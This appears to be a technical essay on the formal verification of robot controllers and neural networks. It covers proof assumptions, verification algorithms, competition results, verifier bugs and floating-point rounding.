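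Evidence for an assumption can also come from sources other than replication. Barwise notes that people can have good reason to trust a model of something they built and understand. If a speed limiter in the motor controller cuts the power when the arm moves too fast, its design is a reason to believe the 2 cm limit on each step, and ten more measurements would add little. Smith points out that people usually accept software because it has worked for a long time where it is used, and regards a proof as "at best added insurance". A long record of use is strong evidence because it covers many conditions, but a policy retrained from a new seed has no such record.

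Recurring results are not always enough to support an assumption. Ten laboratories could all measure errors below 1 cm on matt panels, and errors could still exceed that limit on a glossy one. More accurately, an assumption is as good as all the evidence for it, including design knowledge and experience in use. For learned perception, most of that evidence comes from measurements, so it matters a great deal whether they recur.

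### What nobody has checked

The fourth premise is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The flaky driving simulations and the shirt-folding policy that failed in a rearranged laboratory show instability in the performance of whole systems. Proofs usually assume something narrower, such as a maximum sensor error, which may well be more stable.

Li and colleagues counted assumptions but did not report how many had been tested, or how many of those tests had been repeated. They add that the gaps they found may not exist in deployed systems, so some companies may have better evidence than the published papers contain. In the debris-removal project, some requirements that appeared satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware. This is a direct example of the problem, but one project does not show how common it is.

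The argument that unstable experiments weaken formal guarantees is strongest when a guarantee rests on unstated assumptions. If a paper does not state how accurate the system's perception must be, a second laboratory has no figure to test. Li and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state limits on noise, delay and missed detections, and to report how the guarantee changes as these limits tighten or loosen.

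### Proofs that find mistakes

Writing a proof can be valuable even if its assumptions are shaky. Smith describes a program that must split a number C into factors A and B with A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but is useless. The finished proof would not reveal this mistake, but Smith grants that trying to write one often does, because it forces people to state exactly what they mean. Similarly, a designer who gives the cup robot a threshold of 2 cm will find that the proof works only if the sensor is perfect, and can see without an experiment that the design is wrong.

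Crude simulations can be useful for the same reason. Luckcuck cites a study of 33 software bugs from a robot's field tests. The researchers could reproduce all but one of them in a low-fidelity simulation. The study covered only one robot, and reproducing a known bug is easier than finding a new one, but the result suggests that many field failures do not depend on fine physical detail.

Proofs can also help with testing. Engineers often know how a controller should respond to only a few simple commands. *Testing CPS with Design Assumptions Based Metamorphic Relations and Genetic Programming* describes an approach that instead checks the controller against guarantees from control theory, which apply whenever the design assumptions hold. If a run meets the assumptions but violates a guarantee, the software does not match the design.

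A proof also changes what a laboratory must measure. To show by trials alone, with 95% confidence, that the gripper hits the panel in fewer than one placement in 10,000, the laboratory would need about 30,000 placements without a collision. At 30 seconds each, these would take 250 hours. With the proof, it could instead check for sensor errors above 1 cm. At 50 readings per placement, it would need about 1.5 million readings without such an error. Collecting them would take 42 hours at ten readings a second and put no cups at risk. Both figures assume independent measurements, which is doubtful for readings a tenth of a second apart. The sensor test also supports the same collision limit only if the proof's other assumptions hold.

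None of this makes the proof a guarantee about the real arm. De Millo and colleagues feared that people would trust verified programs too much and remove safeguards. Their example was the programming language Euclid, whose designers made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every program to be verified. Removing the cup robot's contact sensor because of the proof would be the same mistake.

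### How firm the guarantee is

The argument therefore holds in a weaker form, which applies separately to each assumption. If a proof has assumptions A₁ to Aₙ and the list is complete, then

P(G fails) ≤ P(A₁ fails) + … + P(Aₙ fails).

Suppose the speed limiter fails in one placement in a million, the arm's check of its starting position fails about as often, and the camera network exceeds its error limit in 1% of placements. The bound on the collision rate is then almost exactly 1%, nearly all of it from the camera network. If a second laboratory measures 4% for the same network, the bound rises to about 4%, although the proof is unchanged. The true collision rate may be much lower in both cases. Disagreements between laboratories would matter much less if the arm replaced the network with a well-understood distance sensor that had a generous error limit.

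## How neural networks are verified and what is proved

The proof that the cup robot never hits the panel relies on an engineer's rule that lets the arm advance only when the sensor reads more than 3 cm. If a neural network makes that decision instead, somebody has to prove that its outputs always satisfy the rule. Suppose the network takes the reading d, in centimetres, and returns a speed v. The property to prove is that v ≤ 0 for every d from 0 to 3. Testing individual readings can't establish this, because a network that returns v ≤ 0 at 2.1 and 2.2 may still return a positive speed at 2.15.

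Most work on verifying neural networks deals with problems of this form. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the standard definition. A specification is a pair (Φ, Ψ), where Φ describes a region of inputs and Ψ describes the acceptable outputs. For a network N, the verifier has to decide whether

Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(N(x)) for every input x.

A neural network verifier either proves that every input in a given region produces an acceptable output or returns a counterexample, which is an input in the region with an unacceptable output. In practice, it may also run out of time.

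Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other specification. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) calls a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ. Here ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any single input number, so every pixel value in an image may change at once, each by up to δ. Researchers care about this property because tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make an ordinary network mislabel it.

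A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that never reports anything as proved is sound.

### A network small enough to verify by hand

Many networks are built from the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is inactive when z is negative, and outputs 0. Otherwise it is active and passes z on unchanged. Two such neurons make a small network:

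y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

Suppose the specification is y ≤ 1.5. A person can see that y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1, but nobody can simplify a network with thousands of neurons this way.

Bound propagation carries a range of values through the network one step at a time. The simplest version uses intervals. Since x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is sound, but it is too loose to prove y ≤ 1.5 because the calculation treats the two neurons as independent, although they can never both output 1.

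Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem and bounding each part separately. For x from 0 to 1, the second neuron is inactive, so y lies between 0 and 1. For x from −1 to 0, the first neuron is inactive, and y again lies between 0 and 1. Both halves satisfy y ≤ 1.5, which completes the proof. If a half had failed, the verifier would have split it again. Splitting could never prove y ≤ 0.9, because y is 1 when x is 1, so verifiers usually search for counterexamples as well.

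Straight lines often give tighter bounds than intervals. On the range from −1 to 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1,

which proves the property without a split, because the lines keep track of how each neuron depends on x. But lines can be too loose as well. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) never exceeds 0.5 on the same range, yet the best straight lines give a bound of 0.75. After one split at x = 0, they give exactly 0.5.

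If a network has only five inputs, a verifier can split the problem by cutting the input region into smaller boxes. For a small colour image with 3,072 numbers, halving the range of each number once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so verifiers usually split on whether a particular neuron is active instead.

### Why exact verification is hard

Once the state of every ReLU neuron is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can check it quickly. A network with n ReLU neurons has at most 2ⁿ combinations of states, so complete verification is possible in principle by checking each one, but a network with 300 neurons can have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

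Solver-based methods write the search for a counterexample as a set of constraints. For the small network, these are −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x) and a + b > 1.5. If no values satisfy all of them, the property is proved. Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, starts from values that may violate the ReLU equations and fixes the violations one by one. It splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only after repairing that neuron five times. On the aircraft networks they tested, splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to determine whether the rest were active or inactive. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that Marabou, a later constraint solver, came third.

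No known method avoids the exponential worst case. Sälzer and Lange (2022) prove in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

The first half shows that a correct "yes" has a short proof. Someone who knows a counterexample can list which neurons it activates, and solving a linear program then confirms that such an input exists. Sälzer and Lange thereby fill a gap left by Katz and colleagues, who had proposed giving the input itself as the proof but had not shown that its numbers could be written with a reasonable number of digits.

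The second half shows that ReLU networks can encode a famously hard logic puzzle. In 3-SAT, the task is to choose true or false for a set of variables so that every clause in a list contains at least one true item out of three. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then 1 − x means "not x", and

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 1 if at least one of a, b and c is true and 0 if none is. Further neurons rule out values between 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, and through 3-SAT on every other problem in the class NP. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is still NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

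### How much the best tools can verify

NP-completeness describes the worst case. The annual competition VNN-COMP tests verifiers on problems that researchers actually pose, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Each problem consists of a network in the standard ONNX file format, a specification in the VNN-LIB format, and a time limit. The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon machines, and each team chooses among three types that cost the same. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

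The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT solved 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows what branching adds. It searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds once, without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, close to the winner's total, but only 544 proofs, partly because it returned no answers on some benchmarks.

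| Benchmark | Input numbers that can vary | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| cersyve, safety certificates for controllers | 2 to 6 | 12 | 12 |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 5,376 | 100 | 99 |
| VGGNet16, photographs | 1 to 150,528 | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
| Vision transformers, small photographs | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
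| Challenging certified training, small photographs | 3,072 or more | 60 | 38 |

All but two of the 209 problems that α,β-CROWN failed to solve involve networks that process or generate images. Size alone doesn't explain the failures. VGGNet16 has 138 million weights, while the vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 but contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU.

The overall figure of 94% depends on the mix of problems, so it is not the chance of verifying a typical network. Almost a third of the problems come from one benchmark that uses very small text classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those. It solved 91% of the rest. The CIFAR-100 benchmark lowers the overall figure because its designers removed the images that simple bounds could verify.

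ACAS Xu shows how much verification has improved. Its 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons, advise an unmanned aircraft whether to turn, given its distance from another aircraft, two angles and two speeds. In 2017, Katz and colleagues needed more than four and a half days of computing to prove one property for 41 of the networks, and got no answer for the other four. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them. Faster hardware accounts for some of the gain.

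MetaRoom is closer to the needs of a robot with a camera, but it covers only very small camera movements. The property to be verified is that a network still recognises an object after the camera moves by about 0.01 mm or turns by about 0.00025 degrees. The smallest camera rotation in Cui and colleagues' robustness tests on simulated robot arms was 2 degrees, 8,000 times as large.

The regions are this small partly because the benchmark represents the camera's movement by letting every pixel vary independently between the lowest and highest values it takes during that movement. The resulting box contains an enormous number of images that no camera position would produce, and the verifier has to prove that the network handles them all.

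### Networks trained to be provable

Instead of verifying whatever network ordinary training produces, researchers can train one that is easier to verify. Ideally, training would minimise the network's error on the worst image within the allowed perturbation of each training image, but finding that image exactly is as hard as verification. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe two substitutes. An attack that searches for a bad image gives an error L_adv that may be too low, because the search may miss the worst case. Interval bounds give an error L_ver that is at least as high as the true worst case. A leading method, MTL-IBP, minimises a mixture of the two:

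α·L_ver + (1 − α)·L_adv.

Researchers report two scores for such networks. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network gives the correct label throughout the region around the image. Ladner and colleagues report both for six networks trained with MTL-IBP, four of which appear here. A perturbation of 8/255 means that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by up to 8.

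| Images and perturbation | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

At the larger perturbation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the network labels 57% of the images correctly, but the verifier can certify only 35%. A better verifier would barely narrow this gap, because only 1.3% of the images are undecided. For most of the other images in the gap, the verifier found a small change that makes the network mislabel the image.

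At the smaller perturbation, the verification results don't establish whether the wider or the narrower network is more robust. The wider network has the lower certified accuracy, but if every undecided image turned out to be robust, its score would rise to 74.6%, against 72.6% for the narrower one. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 verification tasks timed out.

Certified training also suffers from the benchmarking problems that affect robot policies. Kaulen and colleagues found that researchers commonly tune a method's settings on the same test images used to score it. When they chose the settings on separate images instead, every method they checked did worse, so earlier papers had overstated how well these networks perform on new images. Thorough tuning also greatly improved the results of older methods, one of which gained nearly 6 percentage points of standard accuracy over its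 best published result. At the 8/255 perturbation, the methods now perform about equally well, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress there has stalled.

They ran each search for good settings with three random seeds and pooled the best results. This is a fair way to find out what a method can achieve, but it doesn't show how much a network's certified accuracy would vary between training runs.

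### What a robustness proof covers

A certified accuracy of 35% on 10,000 test images means that the verifier has proved the network correct within roughly 3,500 small boxes, each centred on one image. A new photograph will almost certainly lie outside all of them, since it falls outside a box if even one colour value differs from that box's image by more than 8. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) notes that proofs about specific images provide no real guarantee for unseen data. The certified accuracy is still a useful statistical estimate, because about 35% of new photographs from the same source as the test images should be certifiable too.

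A robot could run the verifier on each new image if verification were fast enough. A successful check would show that the network gives nearby images the same label, but not that the label is correct. The robot has no correct label to compare it with, so even a network that labels every image "cat" would count as robust on all of them.

Katz and colleagues also define a global version of robustness, which compares two copies of a network on any two nearby inputs. They could prove it only for small networks. Global robustness also concerns whether a network's outputs are stable, not whether they are correct.

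The boxes also leave out most of what goes wrong with real cameras. Fog, for example, blends each pixel towards grey. If x is the original value, g the grey level of the fog and t its density, a simple model gives

x′ = (1 − t)x + tg.

With g = 200 and t = 0.3, a black pixel changes from 0 to 60, far beyond the limit of 8. Any density above 4% takes a black pixel outside the box. The box also contains countless patterns of faint noise that no weather would produce.

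An engineer who accepts the formula can verify the network against it directly, by adding the formula to the front of the network and letting t range from 0 to 0.3. The region then has one varying number instead of thousands. The proof covers every density of this kind of fog in that range, for this one photograph. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so the formula is only a rough model.

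### No formula for a pedestrian

To prove that a driverless car's network detects every pedestrian, a developer would need an input region Φ that contains exactly the images with a pedestrian in them. *CAMUS* (2019), a proposal for specifying vision systems, points out that nobody can formally determine from the pixels alone whether an image contains pedestrians or where they are. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that defining a pedestrian as something with a head, a torso, arms and legs does not solve the problem, because each of those parts also needs a definition in pixels.

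If somebody found an exact formula for such a task, it could in principle replace the network. Developers train networks for these tasks because they can't write the rule down.

The set of realistic images has no precise definition. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) says that researchers usually approximate it with small regions around the training images. This explains why local robustness dominates the field, as *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) also observes. Specifying local robustness requires only an image that a person has already labelled, not a definition of a pedestrian. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, the property is that at least one of a simplified object detector's boxes still identifies the same object after the image changes slightly.

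The cup robot's camera has the same problem. To verify the 1 cm limit on its distance error, an engineer would need a formula for the true distance in terms of the pixels, and no such formula exists.

A partial solution is to generate the images inside the specification. *Generate and Verify* (2020) uses one network to turn a description of a scene into an image, which is then fed to the network under test. The verifier treats the two as one large network whose input is the description. Since the description includes the true distance, "the estimate is within 1 cm of the true distance" becomes an ordinary specification. *CAMUS* proposes doing the same with a simulator, which must already have the position of each pedestrian.

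One VNN-COMP benchmark tests a network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead from a picture. A second network generates the picture from the true distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings. Out of 21 problems, α,β-CROWN proved 8 and found counterexamples for 12. In a counterexample, the estimate may be wrong, or the generator may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance. The proofs cover only generated pictures, so they may not hold for real ones (the sim-to-real gap).

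### Where the specification is natural

The difficulty largely disappears when the inputs are physical quantities or the correct answer has a mathematical definition. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives the examples of networks that should find the largest of their inputs or sort them. The cup robot's speed network takes a physical quantity as input, a distance in centimetres, and the property "v ≤ 0 for every d from 0 to 3" covers every reading in the danger zone, not just small regions around a few tested ones. If the network is small, a current verifier should be able to prove or disprove this property easily.

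ACAS Xu has five inputs with clear meanings, so engineers can write properties in terms of distance and speed. One property is that the networks should never report that the way is clear when another aircraft is close and directly ahead. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks to which it applied. Earlier developers had tested a collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which left gaps between the tested points. The proof has no such gaps, but it covers only the networks' advice, not whether an aircraft that follows it avoids a collision.

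Safety certificates go further and cover every state that a system can be in, within stated limits. A certificate is a function V, often a network itself, that marks states as safe, for instance by giving them a value of at most 0. If s is the current state and f(s) the next state under the controller, the verifier has to prove two things for every s:

- if V(s) ≤ 0, then s violates no safety constraint;
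- if V(s) ≤ 0, then V(f(s)) ≤ 0.

A system that starts in a safe state will then always stay in safe states, by the same step-by-step argument as in the gripper proof. In the cersyve benchmark, which uses control tasks with two to six state variables, three tools solved all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. Another benchmark tests whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable. Two tools solved all 80 problems, and no other tool solved more than nine. In both benchmarks, the function f is only a model of the machine.

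Proofs for more complicated machines may not be feasible yet, because the number of boxes needed to cover a state space can grow exponentially with the number of variables. A humanoid robot's state includes dozens of joint angles and speeds.

Even a natural specification can be wrong. One of Katz and colleagues' properties was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks. The engineers decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are designed to favour repeating their previous advice, which can outweigh the other aircraft's distance. In a counterexample to a different property, one network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace. This was a real fault, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

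## Why a proof about a network may not cover the network that runs

Suppose a verifier reports that the cup robot's speed network never returns a positive speed for a reading between 0 and 3 cm. The arm could still advance when the reading is 2 cm. The verifier may have a bug and have missed that the property is false even for the network as a mathematical function. Or the property may be true of that function, but the robot's processor rounds its results and so computes a slightly different one.

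Testing the verifier more thoroughly helps only with bugs. A perfect verifier that ignored rounding would still have analysed the wrong function.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

In their report on VNN-COMP 2026, Ladner and colleagues count incorrect results together with another kind of mistake, claiming that a property is false without giving a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Proofs credited | Counterexamples credited | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
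|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (winner) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| ACT | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The list of mistakes doesn't include the other five tools, among them Vibecheck, which came second.

These counts don't show how often a tool's proofs are wrong. Agate is an early version by a single developer, who says a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. A false proof could lead an engineer to put a dangerous network on a robot, which is worse than wasting time on an invalid counterexample. The report doesn't give the number of false proofs among NeuralSAT's 94 mistakes.

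Other false proofs may have gone unnoticed, because the true answers to competition problems are generally unknown. A reported proof counts as correct unless a tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, searches for the extreme values of a network's output and reports a proof if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound", yet the competition credited it with 204 proofs. Most of those properties are probably true, but failing to find a violation doesn't prove them.

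### Problems with known answers

Testing a verifier properly requires knowing the right answers in advance. One of the competition's benchmarks, SAT ReLU, gets them from logic puzzles. Sälzer and Lange proved that a ReLU network can encode a puzzle so that a counterexample exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) explain how to generate such puzzles. For a solvable one, they choose the solution first and add only clauses that agree with it. For an unsolvable one, they start with the contradiction "x₁ and not x₁", then repeatedly replace some clause c with two longer ones, "c or x₂" and "c or not x₂", where x₂ is a variable that c doesn't contain. Since x₂ and "not x₂" can't both be true, the two new clauses can both hold only if c does, so the puzzle remains unsolvable. The competition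 uses 50 puzzles of each kind.

While building these networks, Manino and colleagues found a mistake in Katz and colleagues' original encoding. One condition was supposed to force every input to be close to 0 or 1, but every number between 0 and 1 satisfies it. Manino and colleagues replaced the condition with x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 satisfy in that range.

SAT ReLU covers only one simple type of network. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks of several types with known flaws in some regions. For each flaw, they picked a random point near the edge of the permitted region and trained the network to mislabel it by a small margin, and to label correctly every other point that a standard attack could find. The mislabelled point, or counterexample, must be hard to find because most verifiers run a quick attack first, and finding it would end the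 test before the proof code ran. The 26 networks contain 206 counterexamples that even much stronger attacks missed. They also included regions without a planted flaw, so that developers couldn't assume that every property was false.

Three well-known verifiers reported false proofs. On two of the networks, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" all ten false properties when they split the problem by neuron. Both tools computed bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which mishandled average pooling, an operation that slides a window across an image and averages the values inside it. The code treated the window as always moving by its own width, which wasn't true of these networks. The developers have since fixed the bug.

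SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN both use auto_LiRPA, so agreement between their results is not independent evidence that a proof is correct. Tools that share code can produce the same false proof, which weakens the competition's method of checking tools against each other.

The third verifier, the 2023 version of Marabou, reported proofs of 19 of 20 false properties of vision transformers. In that year's competition, it had reported proofs for an entire vision-transformer benchmark in which no tool found a counterexample. Brix and colleagues link the problem to Gurobi, an external solver that could report that no counterexample existed where one was expected.

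Passing such tests is limited evidence that a tool is sound. The networks are small, and the pooling bug appeared only because somebody had included an unusual pooling layer. The tests also need to keep a mixture of true and false properties. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that every SoundnessBench problem that year had a counterexample. A developer who knew this could have hidden a bug by making the tool never report a proof on that benchmark. The 2026 description says only that some of the problems contain hidden counterexamples. At that point, the organisers were still only planning to explore using known answers in the scoring.

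### When two opposite answers were both correct

A counterexample should be easy to check by running the network on it, but the verifier and the checking program may round differently. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that came within a small tolerance of violating the specification. Ladner and colleagues point out that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct.

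This can happen even with the small network from the last section, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −1 and 1, y never exceeds 1, so a tool that reports a proof of y ≤ 1 is right. Now suppose the organisers accept inputs up to 0.0001 outside that range. This changes the property being checked, and a tool that returns x = 1.00005 as a counterexample is also right, because y is then 1.00005.

Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly inside the stated region. The organisers run the network on that input in one fixed version of the software, and the output must violate the property exactly. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample avoids a penalty, but the near miss doesn't count against a tool that reported a proof. Two tools can therefore still give opposite answers and both avoid a penalty, though only in cases this close. The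 fixed software makes the ruling repeatable, but another machine might round differently, which could reverse the ruling.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also produce a certificate for its result, a record that a much simpler program can check. When the property is false, the counterexample is the certificate. For a true property, *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a tree that records every case the verifier examined, with a short proof for each final case.

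The tree for the small network's property y ≤ 1.5 has one split, at x = 0. When x is between 0 and 1, the two neurons output x and 0. A violation would require x + 0 > 1.5, which contradicts x ≤ 1. The certificate lists which constraints to combine to reach this contradiction, and the checker only has to repeat the arithmetic. The case where x is below 0 works the same way.

Certificates are attractive because verifiers are complicated and hard to prove correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) considers a direct proof that a mature verifier is correct close to infeasible, but reports that researchers have proved a certificate checker correct. The main drawback of certificates is their size, since the number of splits, and therefore the length of the proof, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*,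 2025). Few verifiers produce certificates so far, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them in the competition as a longer-term goal.

If the verifier reads the problem incorrectly and the checker relies on the same reading, checking the certificate also won't reveal the error. Marabou's original checker, for example, is part of Marabou itself, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. Such errors are a realistic worry because, until 2026, each competition tool had its own code for reading specifications, and the tools accepted slightly different syntax. The new version of the specification language has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers.

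### How the order of addition changes the output

Even a correct certificate usually applies to a network that computes with exact real numbers. Processors instead use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round after each operation.

Rounding alone can make a proved property false. The function SoftSign(x) = x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of ReLU, never decreases as x grows. But when Manino and colleagues compute it in 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.9374999 at x = 15.000003.

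The result can also depend on the order of the operations, as in the simulators whose threads finish in varying order. A double-precision number has 53 binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ it can represent only every second whole number. 2⁵³ + 1 falls between two of these, and the computer rounds it to 2⁵³. Subtracting 2⁵³ then gives 0. If the computer subtracts first, 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

A neuron may add hundreds of weighted inputs. A graphics processor adds parts of this sum in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software library and how many images it processes at once. *TAO* (2025) reports that scheduling can also make the result vary between runs on the same machine.

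Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point rounding error can invalidate a verifier's claims. They found pairs of nearly identical images that a network labelled differently, although the verifier MIPVerify had reported that no such pair existed. Different ways of computing the same layer produced different rounding errors, so they had to search for pairs separately for each way.

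### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two meanings of soundness. Let f(x) be the network's exact output, and let r(x, E) be the set of all outputs that the deployed program could produce in computing environment E, which includes the chip, the precision and the possible orders of addition. If the property is that the output is never negative, a theoretically sound verifier reports a proof only if

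f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the region.

A practically sound verifier reports a proof only if

z ≥ 0 for every x in the region that the computer can represent, and every z in r(x, E).

Many verifiers account for their own rounding errors with interval arithmetic, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Szász and colleagues prove that the resulting interval always contains the exact value. It also contains the deployed program's value if that program always adds numbers in one known order and the verifier uses the same order.

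If the order of additions is unknown or varies, the verifier's interval can miss the program's actual output. If the verifier evaluates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, nothing needs rounding, so its interval contains only 1. A program that computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ returns 0. If the verifier had used that order, it would have bounded 2⁵³ + 1 between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2 and obtained the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both results.

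Szász and colleagues prove that adding the largest numbers first does not always give the lowest possible output, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. The more refined bounding methods that verifiers use share the weakness of interval arithmetic, because for a plain sum of constants they reduce to it or to a slightly wider version of it.

In tests of eight verifiers, each one wrongly certified at least some of the networks built to behave differently in different computing environments. The verifiers were MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono.

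### Whether such small differences matter

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a sum like 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, so one could reasonably object that rounding affects only inputs very close to a decision boundary, or networks that somebody has sabotaged. Jia and Rinard had to adjust each image's brightness until the verifier could only just prove robustness, which fits this view.

The best evidence comes from *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), which looked for false certificates on three ordinary image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic. They exist, but only for perturbations between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in size. The certificates people use cover perturbations of 0.141 to 0.3, at least 70,000 times larger. At those sizes, a search starting from ordinary test images found no false certificates.

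The objection is therefore largely right for ordinary networks in 32-bit arithmetic, although a search that finds nothing does not prove it. For these networks, bugs in the verifier are probably a bigger danger than rounding. The pooling bug, which was unrelated to rounding, produced false proofs in two leading tools.

When Murray sabotaged the three classifiers by altering their weights, they lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but the search refuted 0.25%, 2.5% and 7.9% of their certificates. The verifier could not distinguish the altered networks from the originals because it analysed them in exact arithmetic. This is a serious risk for anyone who installs a network from an untrusted supplier.

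Lower precision also makes rounding matter more. Murray found false certificates in 16-bit arithmetic for perturbations of about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³, thousands of times larger than those in 32-bit arithmetic. Manino and colleagues note that specialised chips often favour 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers.

The effect of rounding also depends on how the output is used. If rounding changes the cup robot's speed from 0 to 0.000001 cm per second, nobody will notice. But the ACAS Xu networks choose the advice with the lowest of five scores, so when two scores are almost equal, a difference in the last digit can change the advised turn.

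### Proofs that allow for rounding

An engineer can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stronger property. If rounding can change the cup robot's speed by at most 0.001, a proof that the exact speed is at most −0.001 guarantees that the computed speed is never positive. This requires a reliable limit on the rounding error. For a sum of n numbers, a standard one is approximately

(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

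where u is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision. It holds for every order of addition, so nobody has to find the worst one. For 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, the limit is about 4, which covers both 0 and 1 but is very loose.

Murray uses limits of this general kind to certify image classifiers. Let m be the margin by which the chosen label's score beats another label's, and let L be the most that this margin can change per unit of change in the image. In exact arithmetic, the label is safe against perturbations of size ε if m > Lε for every other label. Murray's check requires

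m > Lε + E,

where E limits the effect of rounding throughout the region around the image. The extra term lowers certified accuracy, though measuring the network's actual rounding errors against a 64-bit run before deployment recovers part of the loss:

| Data | Exact arithmetic | 32-bit arithmetic | 32-bit, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
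| Fashion MNIST, clothing | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| HIGGS, particle physics | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

For most of these networks the method adds little overhead, and each check takes milliseconds. The method doesn't work in 16-bit arithmetic, where it certified nothing. It also assumes that the deployed software follows the standard rules for rounding. Murray used a proof assistant to check the theory, but the program that issues the certificates is unverified Python, so it could contain a bug.

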